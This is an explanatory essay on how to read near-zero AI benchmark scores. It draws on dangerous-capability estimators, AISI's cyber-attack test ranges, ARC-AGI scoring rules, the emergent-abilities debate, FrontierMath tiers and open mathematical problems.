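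Splitting a question into sub-questions gives away part of the solution, because the sub-questions show which facts in the picture matter and in what order to use them. A model might answer every sub-question correctly and still fail the main question, where it has to work this out itself. It might also fail a sub-question but answer the main question correctly, if it finds a solution that doesn't need that step. People also have to write and check each sub-question, which takes time.

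### Milestones and expert help

Safety testers encountered near-zero scores early because they test models on tasks they hope the models cannot do. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate a success rate too low to observe directly.

Their milestone method divides a long task into ordered stages. A tester sets up the situation at the start of each stage, runs the model from there several times, and then multiplies the stages' success rates. Suppose a model passes 10 of 20 runs at the first stage of a three-stage task, 4 of 20 at the second and 2 of 20 at the third. Its estimated chance of completing the whole task is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, 60 complete runs would include no successes about 55% of the time.

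The other method measures how much help a model needs. At each step the model proposes several actions, and a human expert picks the best one. If the expert chooses from ten proposals at three steps, the model's estimated chance of finding the same path alone is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.1%.

Later that year, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Axel Højmark and colleagues compared both estimates with agents' actual success rates. The milestone method underestimated success on many realistic tasks. The expert method underestimated it on every task, and by a wider margin.

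The expert method fails because it treats the chosen action as the only one that would have worked. If four of the ten proposals at each of the three steps would have worked, the model's real chance of success is $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, which is 64 times the estimate. The milestone method fails partly because a model may finish a task while skipping a stage.

The milestone method also assumes that success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case where this assumption fails. Suppose everything goes right in 10% of runs and everything goes wrong in the rest. The model then passes each of two stages 10% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives an estimated 1% chance of completing the task. The true figure is 10%, because the model completes the task in every good run. In a safety test,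 this underestimate makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

Multiplying success rates also gives no useful estimate when the model fails at every stage, because the product is zero. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that such a record can still limit how capable the model might be. For four stages with ten failed runs at each, they calculate how many times a model could attempt the whole task before its chance of completing it might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The record is consistent with a success rate of up to about 9% at each stage, which would produce four successes in a row about 0.006% of the time. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would rule out only completion rates above about 9%.

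The answer depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the record of forty failures rules out a 1% risk for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt means one try at one stage. If the model keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 attempts. The same record can therefore be strong or weak evidence of safety, and a tester has to know which case applies before quoting the result.

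This calculation also assumes that the model does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points, and that it cannot bypass a stage. Testing from those starting points cannot confirm either assumption, and Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that models can often bypass a stage.

### Did completed steps give warning?

AISI records how far a model gets in a test, as well as whether it finishes. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None finished, so a score based on complete solutions would have been zero for all seven. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

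Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also moved models off the floor, improving results by up to 59% with no sign of levelling off. A tester who stops models early may therefore mistake the effect of a small budget for a lack of ability, though the larger budget costs ten times as much.

The table shows what happened on this network and on two others that AISI built.

| Test | Results before any complete solution | Results after |
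|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Average of 9.8 steps in February 2026, best run 22 | First solved in April 2026; by May, one model solved it in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system, 7 steps) | Average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps for the newest models, best run 3 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts by May 2026 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none of its attempts | GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 |

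On The Last Ones, the step count showed that models were improving but was a poor guide to when they would finish. The average number of steps completed had risen by about 0.45 a month for 18 months. At that pace, reaching all 32 would have taken about four more years, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the test about two months later. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the error, because the average comes from a budget of 10 million tokens and AISI allows up to 100 million. A newer version of the same model produced the 6 solutions in 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

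The number of steps completed is also a poor measure of progress, because some steps take much longer than others. The best run before April completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that the whole job requires. The remaining ten steps would therefore average about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the first 22. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser scoring method that groups the steps into nine milestones. Grouping gives a run of trivial steps less weight, but the milestones may be unequal too.

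In February, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps in Cooling Tower, and within about three months a model had completed it. A test with few steps can go from very low scores to solved almost at once, because there is little partial progress to observe beforehand.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and meant it to be much harder than the other two ranges, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote after the results in December 2026, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A configuration error also gave the models more starting access than intended, which may have made the network somewhat easier.

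The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models is very unlikely to be luck. Eleven solutions in eleven runs make a true solve rate below about 76% implausible. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed ten out of ten attempts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%, so the two ranges would not overlap.

The headline results for Zero Energy count only complete solutions, so they do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol had almost finished or had barely started. Counting steps might have shown AISI that a solution was close. But AISI says that the newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its networks before. A step count for an older model cannot reveal an ability that the model lacks, so it might also have shown very little.

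Easier tests gave a more useful comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports both models' results on FrontierCyber, a four-tier set of challenges on real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
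| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy (complete runs) | 0% | 100% |

The two models look equally weak on the Elite tier and completely different on Zero Energy. The newer model succeeds two to four and a half times as often on the three lower tiers, and only those tiers give any idea of how much it improved. The tier names are at best a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones.

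### How a scoring rule can create a floor

Scores can sit near zero even when a model gets somewhere on most tasks, if the rule for awarding credit is strict enough. ARC-AGI-3, in which players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, is an example. In the rules that the foundation published in April 2026, a player's score on a level depends on how many actions they took compared with people. If the human baseline is $h$ actions and the model used $a$, the level earns

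$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that beats the baseline on a level can score slightly above 100% for it. Completing a level in twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25%, three times as many earns 11%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model cannot make up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently.

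About ten people tested each game, and the baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by the upper-median player among those who completed it. Nearly half of the people who finish a level need more actions than that and would score below 100%. Someone who took one and a half times as many actions as the baseline would score 44%. Because the baseline leaves out people who never finished the level, a score of 100% represents a capable player, not the average person who tried the game.

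ARC Prize Foundation squares the ratio of human actions to model actions to separate efficient players from wasteful ones more sharply. Under a plain ratio, a model that used twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit. Squaring widens the score gaps between models that use fewer than twice as many actions as people, but it narrows the gaps between models that use more. Two models that take 1 and 1.25 times the human count are 20 points apart under the plain ratio and 36 points apart when squared. Two that take 5 and 10 times the human count go from 10 points apart to only 3. The rule therefore makes strong models easier to tell apart and weak models harder, which is the wrong choice for a benchmark on which every model starts out weak.

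The table shows four invented players' scores on one five-level game under three scoring rules. The first counts only the weighted share of levels completed, the second multiplies each level by the plain ratio, and the third is the official rule.

| Player | Levels completed | Actions compared with people | Completion only | Plain ratio | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five | 3 times | 100% | 33% | 11% |
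| B | First two | Same | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | First three | 2 times | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| D | First only | 3 times | 7% | 2% | 0.7% |

The official rule ranks player B, who gave up after the second level, above player A, who finished the game. That is defensible if the benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns, which is the foundation's stated aim, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which system can finish the game.

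The rule also makes very low scores ambiguous. At release, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The public games average about seven levels, and in a seven-level game the first level is worth 1/28 of the score. A model that completed only the first level of every game, taking three times as many actions as people did, would score 0.4%, the score Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview received. A model that matched people on the first level of six of the 55 games and failed every other level would also score 0.4%. A builder would want to know which of these two weaknesses a model has.

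A limit on the number of actions can push low scores even closer to zero. To save money, the foundation stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A player must complete each level to reach the next, so a stopped model also scores nothing on the later levels. The foundation describes the effect on scores as negligible because a level that takes longer than that would earn less than 4% anyway, but this leaves out the later levels. A model might play the first level of a five-level game at human speed, need six times the human number of actions to work out the second, and then play the last three at human speed. It would score about 87% without the limit and 7% with it. Such a recovery may be rare, but a benchmark about learning unfamiliar rules should be able to detect it.

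Strict scoring did not cause most of the low scores, however. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran four configurations of three later models on the 25 public games under the official harness. They scored 1.2% to 20.2% and won zero to six games, so counting only wins would have given 0% to 24%. When two of the models could take notes and run code, they won 14 and 15 games (56% and 60%) and scored 58.7% and 62.3%, close to their win rates. A third harness raised scores to between 86.1% and 99.2%, so the harness mattered far more than the squaring.

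A floor caused by the scoring rule is easier to remove than one caused by the tasks, because anyone with a record of the actions taken on each level can recalculate the scores under another rule without running the models again. ARC Prize could publish the share of levels completed alongside the official score with little extra work. Rescoring can't undo the effect of the cut-off, which discards the later levels before anyone can score them.

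### The dispute over all-or-nothing metrics

The same issue was central to a larger debate about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. Researchers had used the term *emergent* for abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that seemed absent in small language models and present in large ones, with little in between. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from how researchers scored the answers.

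Their argument uses the arithmetic of the split questions in reverse. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Accuracy per digit improved steadily, but the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the smaller models seemed to have no ability at all. When the researchers instead counted how many changes it would take to correct each answer, the same answers improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, the smaller models scored above chance even under right-or-wrong scoring. On a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported sudden abilities appeared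 under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

Jason Wei, whose earlier work had popularized the idea of emergent abilities, replied in a 2023 essay that people care about the strict score. If someone asks for a sum, an answer that is off by one is wrong, and any credit for closeness is arbitrary. A sharp rise in correct answers matters to users even if another measure rises smoothly. He is right about usefulness, but his argument doesn't help a researcher who sees only zeros and wants to know whether the strict score is about to rise.

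Other evidence suggests that some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. They found that on certain tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even under scoring that gives credit for partly right answers. A smoother metric therefore cannot be relied on to show progress on every task, because on some tasks there may be none until the loss is quite low.

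After a model has solved a task, it is fairly easy to find a measure that rose smoothly beforehand. Until then, a benchmark builder has to guess which partial successes matter, and a wrong guess could produce a flat line or a false alarm. The 2023 result is strongest for arithmetic, where closeness to the right answer is easy to define, and weaker for proofs and network attacks, where a model can complete most steps of an approach that can't succeed.

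Partial credit can put models in the wrong order. Suppose one model always completes the first 15 steps of a 20-step job but can never do the sixteenth, while another gets each step right 90% of the time. If a run ends at the first error, the first model averages 15 steps and the second about 8, so a step count strongly favours the first. But the first model never finishes the job, and the second finishes it about 12% of the time.

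Listing the step at which each run stopped shows this difference, which an average hides. The first model's runs all stop at the same step, which suggests that the model lacks one ability, or perhaps that the step is faulty. The second model's runs stop at many different steps, which suggests that it can do every step but not reliably, so a few more attempts may produce a complete solution. More attempts wouldn't help the first model, but a new version that learned the missing step could go from never finishing to finishing nearly every time.

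## Testing whether very hard benchmarks tracked progress

The ARC benchmarks have more than six years of recorded scores, and the leading language models started near zero on every version. Later results make it possible to check what those low scores meant.

Competition entries need to be tracked separately from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because their computing budgets are very different. In 2024, a competition entry had 12 hours on one graphics card, without internet access, to solve 100 hidden tasks, which is about $10 of computing (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*). The limit is now $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. ARC Prize puts the retail cost of running o3-preview on 100 tasks at about $2,700 in its cheaper setting and $456,000 in its more expensive one.

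| Competition | Benchmark | Winning score on the private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | 33% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.6% |

The 2026 results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the next table are from the Standard harness, which limits what a model can carry forward between moves.

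| Date | Frontier model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3-preview | 75.7% | | |
| April 2025 | o3 | 53% | under 3% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Best model at the time | | | under 1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
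| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% |

Frontier models took more than four years to get from zero to 60% on ARC-AGI-1, about eleven months on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. Models have improved faster, but companies have also paid more attention to the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading AI companies published ARC scores for their models in 2025.

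The two records have also converged, partly because entrants began using general language models themselves. In 2025 the winning entry scored 24%, well behind the best commercial model, but a year later the gap was less than five points. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that compresses an open model of 176 billion parameters to fit the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another copy revises their answers. The system scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

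### What each version could separate

Each version of ARC-AGI separated frontier models well for only part of the time it was in use. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 38 entries from June to November 2026, and ten of them scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Those ten range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the harder test still separates the strongest from the weakest, but only barely.

In April 2025, the released version of o3, then the best model, scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which revealed little about the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that the foundation therefore also tested it on ARC-AGI-1, an older and easier benchmark with a broader range of difficulty.

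Nineteen of the 38 entries have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The rank correlation between the two is 0.89, so the tests rank the models similarly. Seven of the nineteen scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-3, and among those the correlation falls to 0.54, which chance could easily produce with so few models. The same seven scored from 53% to 82% on ARC-AGI-2. The 0.89 figure is approximate because the published ARC-AGI-3 scores of the strongest models come from the more generous Provider Adapter harness.

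Among the strongest models, ARC-AGI-3 separates systems that ARC-AGI-2 cannot. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored between 91% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, which has too few tasks (120) to rank them. Under the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, they scored 49.8%, 70.3% and 81.2%, according to Faisal. With provider adapters, all three scored above 97%, so the 31-point spread may reflect how well each model works from its own notes more than how well it learns a new game.

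### The long floor on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's models gained only five points on ARC-AGI-1 between 2020 and 2024. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that progress towards general intelligence had stalled. They thought models had grown and memorized more data while their generality stayed "roughly static". The 2023 criticism by Moskvichev and colleagues suggests that models may instead have been getting better at this kind of reasoning while the tasks were too hard to show it.

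The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the floor hid steady gains, newer models should have solved at least a few more ARC tasks than older ones, and scores on other reasoning tests should have risen over the same years. If one ability was missing, ARC scores should have stayed flat even as models grew, then risen quickly once developers added that ability. Scores on tests that reward memory should have risen even without it.

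"Roughly static" is too strong a description of the ARC scores, because the test's floor hid a large improvement. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 9%. By the rule of three, failing all 400 tasks is consistent with a true solve rate of up to 0.75%. A rise from 0.75% to 9% multiplies the odds of success by 13, a gain of about 2.6 logits, and the true gain could be larger. On a test of medium difficulty, the same gain would take a model from 22% to 78%.

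Scores on other tests rose over the same period. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who built both the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, measured GPT-3 at about 5% on MATH's competition problems and 44% on MMLU's academic questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored about 77% on MATH and 89% on MMLU. The MMLU result fits either explanation, because that test mostly rewards knowledge. The MATH result is harder to reconcile with a missing ability, since the problems take several steps to solve. But many similar math problems are online with worked solutions, while the creators of ARC tried to make every puzzle unlike the others.

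The speed of the later rise favours the explanation that earlier models lacked an ability the tasks required. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3-preview that December, the score on the same 400 tasks rose from 9% to 82.8%, a gain of 3.9 logits in seven months. If models had been improving at that pace since 2020, they would have gained about 27 logits by the time GPT-4o appeared, and GPT-3 would have had less than one chance in a trillion of solving a typical task. That is not believable, so progress did speed up in 2024. Some of the speed-up came from spending more on each task and from practice, because o3-preview made six attempts at each task and had trained on ARC's public training puzzles.

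The foundation thinks models lacked the ability to adapt to a new problem while working on it. The best evidence comes from *test-time training*, in which a developer briefly retrains a small language model on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Chollet and colleagues say that no model that predicts the answer grid directly, without such adaptation, scored above 11%, while a team that used test-time training won the 2024 competition with 53.5%. The comparison is not clean, because the same report lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted directly, at 14% on the semi-private tasks, and because teams that used test-time training also trained their models beforehand on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles.

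Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fits the missing-ability explanation poorly. It answered without long reasoning, yet it scored 21% on the public tasks, the same as o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 12 points above GPT-4o, a gap of nearly five standard errors. Ordinary models were therefore already beginning to score above the floor when reasoning models arrived.

GPT-4o also did far better than 5% with help, scoring 43% on the semi-private tasks. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model debug the most promising ones. The higher score supports the foundation's view that GPT-4o lacked a way to test its own ideas. However, a program that used brute-force search and no language model reached 40% on the private tasks with far less computing, so search may account for much of GPT-4o's improvement.

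The ARC Prize Foundation makes the stronger claim that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the arrival of this kind of reasoning. The AIME, a US mathematics contest, is a counterexample. In September 2024, three months before o3-preview's ARC result, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of that year's AIME problems and the reasoning model o1 solved 74%. On ARC's semi-private tasks, o1-preview was only four points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

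So the long period of scores near the floor hid real gains, and progress then did accelerate. ARC-AGI-1 showed that acceleration clearly, but an ordinary contest for strong school students showed it earlier, with 30 problems instead of 100.

The programs that entered ARC-AGI-1's competitions scored 20% or more from the start, so their scores were never stuck near zero. Scores rose from 20% in 2020 to 33% in 2023, a gain of about two standard errors, and then to 53.5% in 2024, a gain of three more. These gains may be slightly inflated because all the competitions used the same 100 private tasks. Organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks by the end of 2024, and each score gave entrants a little information about which approaches suited those particular tasks.

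### Training on puzzles like the ones in the test

A score can rise from near zero because a model reasons better or because it has practised on similar tasks. ARC Prize (2025) suspects that practice explains part of the rise on its first two benchmarks. It says that models are overfitting them, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and that it does not know how much this helps.

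Its main evidence is a few words in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received each grid as rows of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, as ARC does. It had almost certainly seen ARC material in training and recognized the format. But the public ARC puzzles have been online since 2019, so any model trained on a large share of the internet would probably have seen them. Recognizing the format does not show how many hidden puzzles the model solved because of it.

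Besides letting a model read old puzzles, a developer could have it practise on puzzles it makes itself. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, has a program check the answers and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model may have practised on puzzles similar to most of the hidden ones without seeing any of them. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this if the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones.

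Nobody outside the companies knows whether they did this, but competition teams did something similar openly. The 2025 winners trained a model with 4 billion parameters on large amounts of synthetic puzzle data. The much smaller Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters and no training on ordinary text, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues. GPT-4.5, a very large general model, scored 10% on ARC-AGI-1. The small network cannot hold a conversation or write a program, so an ARC score measures skill at this kind of puzzle and is not enough on its own to show general reasoning.

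Beger and colleagues replaced ARC's digits with other symbols, which gives a rough idea of how much familiarity with the digits helps a model. On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the change lowered GPT-5.2's score by about half a logit. The rise from o3's 3% to GPT-5.2's 23% was about 2.3 logits, so familiarity with the digits could account for up to a quarter of it. Practice may have contributed more in total, because new symbols do not remove a model's familiarity with ARC's typical rules.

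Reasoning models improved elsewhere in the same year, so the ARC gains were probably not all due to practice. Chollet and colleagues cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at a world programming final. But developers can also generate practice problems and check the answers automatically in mathematics and programming, so these results do not settle whether models had become better at unfamiliar kinds of problem.

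ARC-AGI-3 came closer to testing whether high scores came from practice on grid puzzles, because its games looked nothing like the older puzzles. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. We would expect such a drop if the high ARC-AGI-2 score came only from practice. But the games also required exploration and planning, which the older puzzles did not test, and the harness discarded the model's reasoning between turns. OpenAI notes that the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Its low score on ARC-AGI-3 was therefore a poor guide to its general reasoning.

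Recordings of the games show how earlier training can interfere with a model's play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew and models that cleared a level without learning its rules. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Those scores can't be used to rank the two models, but the recordings gave developers specific problems to fix.

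By late 2026, the concern had shifted from low scores to how laboratories were raising them. The Decoder argued in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* that laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. A test everyone is trying to beat loses its value as a warning of new abilities, however hard it was at launch.

### FrontierMath's tiers

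We can ask the same questions about FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert mathematics problems that ordinary people could not solve. Epoch AI released it in November 2024, and Glazer, Erdil and colleagues (2024) report that leading models solved under 2% of the problems. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess.

Experts sorted the problems by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 have 300 problems, ranging from hard undergraduate level to early-career researcher level. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, has 50 problems closer to research.

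Scores on the first three tiers stayed near zero for only weeks. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. The released version solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power. It had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, though Epoch AI said the company had agreed not to train on them. Both scores are well above 2%, but the gap between them is larger than the rise in scores from launch to Epoch AI's measurement.

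Human experts also found the problems very hard. In 2025, Epoch AI invited about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts to compete in eight teams, each with four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the eight teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or five problems to the average team's four or so, a difference small enough that chance could easily reverse it. The 19% is the fairer comparison because the 35% combines the successes of all eight teams.

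Some of the failures came from errors in the benchmark. Early re-checks by Epoch AI suggested that between 5% and 10% of the problems needed correction. If 10% are faulty, they could account for up to a sixth of the failures of a model that scores 40%.

The scores of three models released at the end of 2025 show what the tiers add. OpenAI reported the scores for its two models, and Epoch AI reported those for Google's. The tests used 290 private problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 from Tier 4.

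| Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | All 338 problems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31.0% | 12.5% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.3% | 14.6% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.6% | 18.8% | 35% |

Every model did at least twice as well on the lower tiers as on Tier 4, so the experts' labels correctly ranked the difficulty of groups of problems. GPT-5.2 led on the lower tiers and Gemini 3 Pro led on Tier 4, but both leads were smaller than one standard error, so they are weak evidence that the models differ in kind. On Tier 4, Gemini 3 Pro solved nine problems and GPT-5.2 solved seven.

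The improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is clearer. GPT-5.2 scored 9 points higher on Tiers 1 to 3, or 2.3 standard errors, but solved only one more problem on Tier 4. Someone who looked only at Tier 4, the hardest tier, would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

The tiers therefore ranked these models no better than a single score would have, since most of the problems are in the lower tiers and the combined score gives the same order. Splitting the test does show how hard the problems were for each model, and it leaves room for improvement after models solve the easier ones. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro, a version that reasons for longer, had solved 31% of Tier 4, the hardest tier. A year earlier, that tier had been too hard to show such gains.

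### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are the hardest tasks anyone could set, since no person has solved them. They need no human baseline, and their answers can't be in training data. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was unproven until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

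The Riemann hypothesis, used as a measure of progress, produced a long series of failures and then one success. Suppose four generations of a model have abilities of 6, 7.5, 9 and 10.5, and an open problem has a difficulty of 10. Their chances of solving it in one attempt are 2%, 8%, 27% and 62%. The first three generations have a two-in-three chance of all failing, although each is much more able than the last.

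The result is also only pass or fail, so it cannot show how close earlier models came or which of two later models is better. It also depends on the person guiding the model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Another model with another guide might have succeeded earlier or not at all. The task can be used only once, because any model trained after November 2026 may have had the proof in its training data.

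The search for elliptic curves of high rank is equally beyond what people had done, but it gives graded results. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$. One solution is $x = 3$, $y = 5$, and a simple geometric rule generates every other solution in fractions from it. The *rank* is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest this way, apart from a finite number of special ones. This curve has rank 1. Curves of high rank are extremely rare, and mathematicians compete to find them.

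Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by only one over the next 18 years. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Elkies had pioneered. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes the contest. Checking such a claim is easier than finding the curve. The finder publishes the curve and 32 solutions, and a computer confirms that the solutions fit the equation and are independent. The record is a lower bound because this check does not rule out further independent solutions.

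The four invented generations show why graded results help. Suppose a search has five targets, with difficulties 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, instead of the single open problem.

| Generation | Chance of solving the open problem | Average number of the five targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 62% | 3.7 |

Results on the targets rise steadily with ability, while the result on the open problem will most likely change only once, at the end. A tester can also use the five targets to compare models, even if all of them are some way from the record.

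A record is still an imperfect measure. It is the best result from everyone who tried, so it can rise because more people searched or because someone spent more on computing. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. If they do, the record could stop rising while models continue to improve, and all models that reach the limit would look equally good.

Running the search as a benchmark avoids most of these problems. Each model gets the same computing budget and the same published papers, and its score is the highest rank it finds. A weak model might find a curve of rank 10 and a stronger one a curve of rank 20, both far below the record. The same program checks both answers, and the scale extends beyond the record.

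Many open problems have no such scale, but a collection of them can supply one. If a builder assembles fifty unsolved problems of different difficulty, the number solved can rise gradually even though each problem is either solved or not. A program needs to be able to check the answers, or else experts must spend weeks on each claimed proof. Epoch AI chose problems with that property for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection launched in 2026. The builder can only guess at the difficulties in advance, and some problems may have no solution, so the collection needs a fair number that specialists expect to be solvable soon.

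## Keeping one scale as models improve

A test set at the right difficulty becomes too easy as models improve. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, expanded its set of software tasks, raising the number that take skilled people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Five weeks later the set was nearly saturated, according to a METR researcher's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In May, METR added a notice to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that results for the strongest models were unreliable.

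Replacing easy tasks with harder ones gives scores room to rise again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If last year's best model solved 60% of the old tasks and this year's solves 40% of the new ones, the percentages don't show which model is better. A benchmark builder can keep some old tasks in the new version, combine many benchmarks into one index, measure difficulty by how long tasks take humans, or start a new test and give up on a common scale.

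### Anchor tasks

Exam boards often reuse a few questions from one year to the next, which lets them tell whether scores rose because the students were stronger or because the exam was easier. Benchmark builders can do the same with *anchor tasks*, which appear in both the old and new versions of a test.

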